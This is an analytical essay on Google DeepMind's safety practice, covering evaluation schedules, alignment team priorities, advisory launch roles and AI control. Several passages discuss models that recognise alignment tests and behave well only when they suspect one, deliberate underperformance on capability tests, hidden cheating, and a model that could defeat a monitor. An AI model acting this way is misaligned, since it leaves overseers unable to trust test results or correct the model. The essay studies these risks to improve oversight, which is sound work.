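In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, published two weeks after the Argon report, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a model he described as Google's strongest, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities and better performance on long tasks. Both are directly relevant to the dangers the framework tracks. A schedule like this gives evaluators very little time if they have to run a complete set of tests for every release.

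Shah argues against tying capability tests to each launch, and the margin calculation supports his position well. The need for a new test depends on how far capabilities have moved since the last one, and a launch is a poor measure of that. A company may release three versions of a model that differ mainly in price, and it would learn almost nothing new from testing each one in full. It may also use a much stronger model internally for months before any launch. If that model could evade oversight or speed up AI research, a test just before release would come too late.

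A regular schedule also frees evaluators from the pressure of a launch date. If they find something strange a week before a release, they have to either accept a quick explanation or ask for an expensive delay. With a sufficient safety margin, they can spend a month investigating while the model is still well below the danger level.

The best argument for testing at launch is that a release gives a great many people access, and some of them will find better ways to elicit a capability than the evaluators did. If the company publishes the weights, it can't take them back. Outsiders can also see a launch and ask whether the company ran its tests, but they can't as easily tell when it has missed an internal deadline.

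Version 3.1 is a compromise between these positions. Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. For later versions, it first checks for meaningful new capabilities or material gains in performance, and repeats the full assessment only if these could undermine the reasons for considering the risk acceptable. This avoids unnecessary tests if the initial check is reliable. But the check relies partly on general benchmarks, and a new version could become much better at one dangerous task while its average score barely changes.

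### When models recognise a test

Tests of propensity have become harder to interpret because models increasingly notice that they are being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the company's main set of behavioural tests. The share was higher in scenarios most relevant to losing control of a model, such as those where it might resist shutdown.

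The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026, reports a much higher figure for a newer model. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't measure a trend. A model that considers this possibility also doesn't necessarily conclude that it is in a test or change what it does.

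The effect on a propensity test could still be very large. For example, a model might misbehave in 10% of cases when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does.

| Share of test cases in which the model suspects a test | Misbehaviour in 1,000 test cases | Misbehaviour in 1,000 real cases with no suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 |
| 29% | 71 | 100 |
| 96% | 4 | 100 |

The test is still roughly accurate at 29%, but at 96% developers would see four bad cases and might conclude that misbehaviour was very rare, when the true rate was 25 times the rate they observed.

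Evaluators could look only at the cases in which the model expressed no suspicion, which leaves 40 out of 1,000. Even if the model behaves well in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. The 40 cases probably aren't typical either, since a scenario that doesn't look like a test may also offer little temptation to misbehave. The method also works only while models write down their suspicions. The AI Security Institute reported that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were getting weaker in its pre-release tests.

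More realistic tests would help. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reported that OpenAI has the same problem, and that inconsistent data or unrealistic tool responses can reveal a test to the model. OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and has auditing agents search for misbehaviour. Evidence from real work avoids part of the problem because nobody has to invent a convincing scenario, but developers least want to wait for the most dangerous situations to occur.

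A misaligned model that can never tell a real opportunity from a test has a reason to behave well in both, so its uncertainty may work in the developers' favour. This protection fails if the model finds something that evaluators can't fake. They can simulate a company's email system, for example, but they would struggle to simulate several years of world events or the consequences of stealing billions of dollars.

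Awareness of being tested is less of a problem for capability tests. A model that detects a test usually still tries to pass it, so its score is misleading only if it has some reason to do badly. Google addresses this possibility, which it calls deliberate underperformance, in its chemical and biological assessment of Argon. Developers can also train a model on the tasks. If its score rises sharply after very little training, that would suggest it had been hiding an ability. A capable model might resist this too, but only by continuing to fail while training rewarded success.

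The protection is strongest while models are weak at stealth, because a model that can't deceive its evaluators can't reliably hide what it can do. Once a model reaches the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, a low score on any other test is less convincing. Google DeepMind can then accept the risk either by showing that its safeguards are good enough or by judging that the model is "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. Test awareness most weakens the evidence for that second judgment. For a model that suspects it is being tested 96% of the time, the company would do better to rely on safeguards that work even if the model is misaligned.

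## Dividing effort between Gemini and long-term AGI safety

Safeguards against a misaligned model protect people only once engineers build them into the systems Google runs, and those engineers are usually busy with the next release of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models. The alignment researchers therefore have to divide their effort between helping with current models and preparing for problems that may not appear for years.

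The alignment team published no figures in 2023 on how it divided its effort between Gemini and long-term AGI safety. Krakovna and Shah wrote their March slides before Google announced Gemini, and they named projects and leaders without saying how many people worked on each. Shah gave no split of people or time in his interview. Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), which described the company's safety work to the British government in October, mentions several teams working full-time on ethics, safety and governance research, but not how large they were.

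Any split would have been hard to define. Sparrow, for example, was a prototype chatbot, but it also gave the team practice at supervising stronger systems.

### Why a long-term team works on current models

Shah told Wiblin and Harris that DeepMind already had the capabilities to build many useful products, but it was unclear whether it could get models to use those capabilities as intended. The bottleneck was now alignment, or more broadly, getting a model to do good things and not bad ones. Colleagues who worked on fairness, privacy and disinformation were also suddenly in demand.

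The safety problems that matter for a product only partly overlap with the ones that worry Shah. A chatbot that invents a refund policy costs its owner money whether the error is accidental or deliberate, while Shah's main concern is a model that knowingly deceives people. A model with a hidden long-range goal might also be an excellent product for years. Commercial demand therefore funds only some of the research that long-term safety needs.

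Work on Gemini and work on long-term safety overlap most when the same fault causes trouble both now and later. Anca Dragan, who took charge of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in late 2023, gave an example in her 2024 talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. She described asking a model whether it would make people merely think they were happy if real happiness was too costly to provide. When the model had to explain its answer, it said no because the happiness would be fake, but when it could only answer yes or no, it said yes.

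This inconsistency is annoying for users. It is also an obstacle to a promising long-term idea, which is to ask a model what people would want and then train it towards that. Developers can't rely on this approach while the model's answer changes with the wording of the question.

Shah's other reason was that he planned to advise a lab, probably DeepMind, when it built a dangerous system. He could imagine such a lab choosing a poor way to align the system when the right people could have recommended one that was cheaper and more likely to work.

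Such an adviser has to be senior enough to be heard and know the technical work better than whoever would otherwise have the job. Shah admitted that he hadn't kept up with that work very well over the previous year or two, which he would have considered a much bigger failing if dangerous systems had been close. His argument gives the team a reason to work on Gemini even when Gemini poses no extreme risk, because its members would struggle to advise on changing a production model if they had never done it.

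### Outreach inside the company

Part of Shah's job in 2023 was to get DeepMind to see alignment as part of its core priorities. He told Wiblin and Harris that some colleagues had treated the company as a place to do interesting machine learning and hadn't thought much about AGI. Recent progress had made AGI feel much more real to them, and they had become a little more receptive to arguments about risk. Anxious employees also asked in the safety team's internal chat channels what anyone was going to do.

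The team used to survey Google DeepMind's researchers on their views about safety, including what had changed their minds. Shah recalled in December 2025 that, with perhaps one exception, everyone named an improvement in AI capabilities, such as GPT-4. This suggests that these improvements persuaded more people than outreach did. But people aren't always good at explaining why they changed their minds, and someone who had already heard the arguments may have been quicker to see what GPT-4 implied. Outreach also gives people something to do once they are worried.

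Dragan spends part of her time explaining threat models to Google executives and other companies. She uses a version of the story about a model that earns reward when programmers accept its code. One of the two objections she regularly hears is that a model clever enough to plant a security flaw in Google's code should also be clever enough to know that nobody wants this.

Dragan accepts that the model would know what people want. Around 2015 she worried that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a carefully built house of cards because the robot didn't realise that anyone valued it. Gemini does realise this if someone asks. She now worries that developers have no reliable way to make a model pursue what it knows people want. They train it on human ratings instead, and it may learn to pursue something slightly different.

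The other objection is that a model couldn't work out such a plan in a situation it had never trained on. Dragan replies that predicting what people write may already teach a model some planning, since people plan. Fine-tuning would then only have to direct that ability toward a goal. She thinks that if models can't pursue goals coherently in new situations, there is much less to worry about. Her argument therefore depends on an ability that researchers can test for, which makes it more useful to an executive than a general warning.

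### What reached Google's models in 2023

Most of the people who checked Google's models in 2023 were not alignment researchers. According to Google DeepMind, a separate responsible-development team worked with each model's developers to assess its ethical and safety risks. The Responsibility and Safety Council, a rotating group of senior leaders, then used the assessment and test results to recommend whether the project should go ahead and on what conditions. The company listed alignment among several research areas whose teams contributed to this process, but did not say what the alignment researchers did.

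The company already tested language models for content safety, fairness and inclusion, and was still developing tests for dangerous capabilities. It thought existing models were unlikely to need its planned methods for managing extreme risks, but it wanted to start building those methods. These statements are the closest it came in 2023 to explaining publicly how it balanced present and future risks.

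Google used RLHF to improve Bard, its chatbot at the time, as DeepMind had done with Sparrow. But Google DeepMind linked its work on safe dialogue agents only to Sparrow, which it called experimental, and didn't say what, if anything, Bard's developers had taken from that work.

The team's researchers ran their dangerous capability tests on Gemini 1.0, which Google released in December 2023, and later on Gemini 1.5 and the open Gemma 2 models. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* also mentions work that informed the development of Google's strongest models, but gives no details. It attributes Gemini's safety training to another group.

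Research sometimes reached products through other teams at Google. For example, other teams took up the method that detects made-up answers by asking a model the same question several times. This is a good result for a small research team, which can move on to other research while product engineers do the slow work of making the method fast and reliable.

### A separate group for Gemini

By October 2024 Dragan's organisation had three parts, as *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* describes.

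| Group | Work |
|---|---|
| AGI Safety & Alignment | Technical approaches to existential risk: amplified oversight, interpretability, capability tests and the Frontier Safety Framework |
| Gemini Safety | Safety training for current Gemini models |
| Voices of All in Alignment | Alignment methods that allow for differing values and viewpoints |

After its 39% growth in 2023, the AGI Safety & Alignment team grew by another 37% in the first part of 2024. Together these make

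1.39 × 1.37 ≈ 1.90,

so the team had nearly doubled in less than two years. If it began 2023 with 20 to 25 people, it had roughly 38 to 48 by October 2024. The estimate is rough because the team's boundaries changed in the merger. It also doesn't show that long-term safety was getting a larger share of the company's effort, since the number of people working on Gemini may have grown faster.

Assigning Gemini work and long-term safety research to separate groups keeps release deadlines from displacing the research. Someone with an urgent Gemini problem to fix won't spend that week on a theory of debate. But separation also makes a finished method more likely to go unused, because the researchers who understand it don't control the model, and the team that does has other work to do.

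Shah used to think the team should work on whatever seemed most important. By February 2025 he preferred work that Google would eventually need to build into its own practice, or work that needed something only a large laboratory has, such as its best models, a great deal of computing power or confidential knowledge. He recommended giving other projects to outside collaborators. Over the previous year, about ten team members had supervised some 50 outside researchers, who produced about 25 papers.

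Researchers on the team mostly chose their own projects, provided they could find collaborators and convince Shah that the work had a decent theory of change. He guessed that his own views drove about half of the team's priorities, but said he had made that number up. The balance of effort between current and future models came from many separate decisions, so the team may never have had an official split to publish.

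By December 2025 the team had moved towards putting safety measures into practice. Shah said it mostly knew what to do, and that doing it was the harder part. More than before, the team needed people who would build the obvious solution and get it into use. It had somewhat less need for people who wanted to find the ideal solution and write a paper about it.

Priorities also change as models get stronger. Researchers outside Google had long cited jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, as evidence that companies couldn't align their models. Shah replied that Google DeepMind hadn't been trying to stop jailbreaks, because it didn't think its models could help anyone do serious harm. Once the models were strong enough for misuse to be a real danger, the company began to work on defences. This follows the plan to match safeguards to capabilities, but it leaves developers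 with little practice when they suddenly need the defences to work.

### Advice without a veto

A good idea can take a long time to reach Gemini. Shah explained that developers need one set of weights to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements, including following instructions, answering quickly and handling many languages. A change that improves safety may make the model worse at something unrelated, so developers can make only a few such changes at a time, however much they care about safety.

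Engineers can adjust a filter outside the model fairly quickly to deal with a specific problem. They can also add training examples if someone shows that they improve a safety metric without worsening a few others. A method that reads the model's internal activity and also changes the software around it is much less likely to be adopted, because it may need several teams to cooperate. Shah advised outside researchers to bring a test or a solution, to report how much time and computing power it takes, and to try the simplest method properly before a clever one.

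The team can't stop a launch. In his December 2025 interview, Shah said that if he thought something was wrong with a model, he would tell Dragan, who by then also co-led Gemini's post-training (the fine-tuning that follows pretraining). If she agreed, she would take the concern one level higher and recommend against the launch. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, could overrule them.

Shah disliked the suggestion that his team needed a veto, because it implied that the team and the company were enemies. He saw his job as giving decision-makers the right information. Before every launch, Google tests its models for more ordinary dangers, such as helping someone write a suicide note, and holds back any that do badly enough.

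An advisory role helps with the failure Shah described in 2023, in which leaders want to align a system but don't know the best method. It helps much less if the leaders understand the advice and launch anyway. A formal veto would help in that case only if the company couldn't replace the person who held it. Dragan's second job makes her warnings hard to ignore, but it also makes her partly responsible for the success of the product she might have to delay. Neither problem has a good solution inside the company, which strengthens Shah's case for outside evaluators with real access.

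### Leaving the research assistants to others

In 2023, OpenAI's alignment team, led by Jan Leike, instead prioritized building and aligning an AI system that could do alignment research faster and better than people. Leike argued that this was feasible because alignment research is easier to judge than to produce.

Krakovna and Shah mostly left building such tools to others, since a team of a few dozen people had little reason to compete with companies. AI assistants could already take notes and suggest ideas, and Shah told Wiblin and Harris that somebody else would make these tools because they would be great products.

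A public critic of OpenAI's plan objected that an assistant good at alignment research would also be good at AI research in general, and might speed up dangerous AI development more than alignment. Leike had considered this objection in 2022, and thought an alignment assistant wouldn't change the overall pace because AI would automate machine-learning research anyway once models were capable enough. The critic replied that this doesn't explain why the result would be safe. DeepMind's choice spares it some of the blame for building the tools, but the problem remains because they will be built either way.

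Shah defended the choice again in December 2025. In his view, most alignment research consists of looking at what is going wrong, forecasting a little, and fixing problems with fairly normal machine-learning experiments, which is very similar to the work of making models more capable. An AI system that greatly speeds up one should therefore be able to speed up the other, as long as the company is willing to provide the computing power. He saw little benefit in preparing early, because nobody knew what the automated research would look like.

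Much depends on that willingness. Suppose a company has 40 safety researchers and 1,000 people making its models more capable, then gains AI labour equal to 10,000 researchers. If it gives 1% of that labour to safety, it will have the equivalent of 140 researchers on safety and 10,900 on capabilities. Safety research will have more than tripled, but fallen from 4% of the capabilities effort to about 1.3%. To keep the ratio at 4%, the company would have to give safety about 385 of the 10,000.

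The two kinds of research may also differ in how easily people can check the results. Researchers can measure whether a new training method raises a model's scores. But alignment researchers often disagree about whether a piece of work is progress, as OpenAI's critic pointed out, so an AI system could produce a lot of alignment work without anyone knowing what to keep. Shah agreed that there are differences but expected them to be fairly small by the time AI can automate the research. He was more worried about governance, where the skills are different and many of the people involved may not want to use AI.

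His advice to wait seems harder to defend now that parts of Google's AI research are becoming automated. The company can wait to design automated alignment research, but it needs to decide soon how much AI labour to devote to safety.

The policy of relying on others has worked well in at least one case. Shah said the outside research that had helped Google DeepMind most was Redwood Research's work on AI control, which studies how to use a model safely even if it may be misaligned. His team had always planned to monitor its models, and Redwood contributed a way to measure how well the monitoring works. Shah expected arguments of this kind to be the main case for Gemini's safety inside Google in the medium term.

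### Does useful safety work bring AGI closer?

If unreliable behaviour keeps models out of products, researchers who fix it help Google earn money that it can spend on chips and on training stronger models. Safety work could bring AGI closer in this way even if every researcher involved wanted to slow it down.

Some alignment methods might also make models more capable by improving training directly. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards or penalises every step of a long attempt, including those that made no difference. MONA, which was designed to prevent hidden cheating, judges each step separately. Shah thought this more precise feedback might help current models learn more efficiently, but he was speculating, and the MONA experiments didn't test the idea.

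A common reply is that companies would fix their products anyway, because they lose money if they don't, so the safety team speeds up the fixes very little. This is probably true of the most visible faults, which means the team can claim less credit for fixing them. If another engineer would have done the same work a month later, its main value to long-term safety is what the researchers learned and the influence they gained.

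How much the team speeds up AGI progress also matters. Suppose AGI is five years away and the team's help makes progress 1% faster. AGI then arrives about 18 days sooner, which seems acceptable in exchange for several years of experience with real models. If the team makes progress 10% faster, AGI arrives about five and a half months sooner, and the experience would have to be very valuable to justify that. Nobody has measured the effect, but 1% seems more plausible than 10%, because the team has only a few dozen people and the company has a strong commercial reason to do much of the same work anyway.

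The objection is strongest against work that makes a product more attractive without teaching the team anything new. It is weak against monitoring an agent inside Google or limiting its permissions. These measures cost money, make the agent slightly less convenient, and matter more as models become more capable.

OpenAI's critic raised a different danger, which seems more serious. A company might fix most of the problems that appear in its current models, conclude that it knows how to align AI, and scale up a system that only appears aligned. Gemini 4 Argon's good results in its sabotage tests show how this could happen. A product team could reasonably be pleased with the results, but they can't show what a later model would do if it could reliably defeat the monitor.

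Shah isn't making this mistake, but whether the company makes it depends on who takes part in its decisions. For example, when a penalty was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, someone interested only in the next release might have welcomed the drop in openly discussed cheating and kept the penalty. Google treated the run as a warning. It helps if people who would recognize such warnings work closely with the people who train Gemini.

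### Should the researchers leave?

Geoffrey Irving, who left DeepMind and later joined the British government's AI Security Institute, thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should make a similar move. He told Reed in June 2026 that the companies already have many of them, so one more adds less there than at a government or a non-profit. He accepted that it would probably be bad if they all left at once.

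Researchers tend to answer that nobody else is pursuing their particular agenda. Irving thinks they should see themselves less as irreplaceable specialists and more as people with broad knowledge of AI safety who could advise a government on many questions. If they left, the company would probably continue some of their work.

He also said that in government, unlike at OpenAI or DeepMind, he was close to policymakers and to national security experts, who have information that matters for judging some risks. He said other governments also paid more attention to independent groups such as METR when the institute presented their research alongside its own. This matters to Irving because he wants governments to slow AI development, and he thinks fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could slow it substantially if they agreed.

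As a rough model, suppose that a team's value grows with the logarithm of its size, so that one more person adds about 1/n to a team of n people. A researcher would then add about four times as much to a government team of 10 as to a company team of 40, if the work is equally important in both places. For his argument to justify staying at the company, the work there would have to be at least four times as important per person.

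Shah thinks it is much more important. In December 2025 he said that company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical work actually done to make AI systems safe. Earlier that year he had said that his team's biggest shortage by far was people, and guessed that a modest percentage increase in staff would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. This suggests that the team could still use more people, although he was comparing staff with computing power, not with civil servants.

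Both men have an interest in the answer, since Irving's new non-profit was hiring and Shah leads a team that competes for the same people. Irving also suspects that people who doubt that good behaviour will generalise tend to leave the companies, so those who remain are more optimistic. If he is right, this weakens his own advice, because each sceptic who follows it makes what the companies hear from their own researchers more confident, and the next sceptic's departure matters more than the loss of one researcher normally would.

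The two positions are more similar than they seem. Shah said that if he had to change career, he would most like to work on a public scorecard of companies' safety practices or help governance keep up with AI. He had also told Wiblin and Harris in 2023 that people outside the labs are better placed to define what a responsible lab looks like, because insiders have a conflict of interest.

His test for choosing projects is also a reasonable way to decide who should leave. A researcher who is putting a monitor into Google's systems, or whose experiments need its strongest models, would be hard to replace from outside. Researchers who don't need access to those systems or models have much less reason to stay, because they could do most of their work elsewhere.
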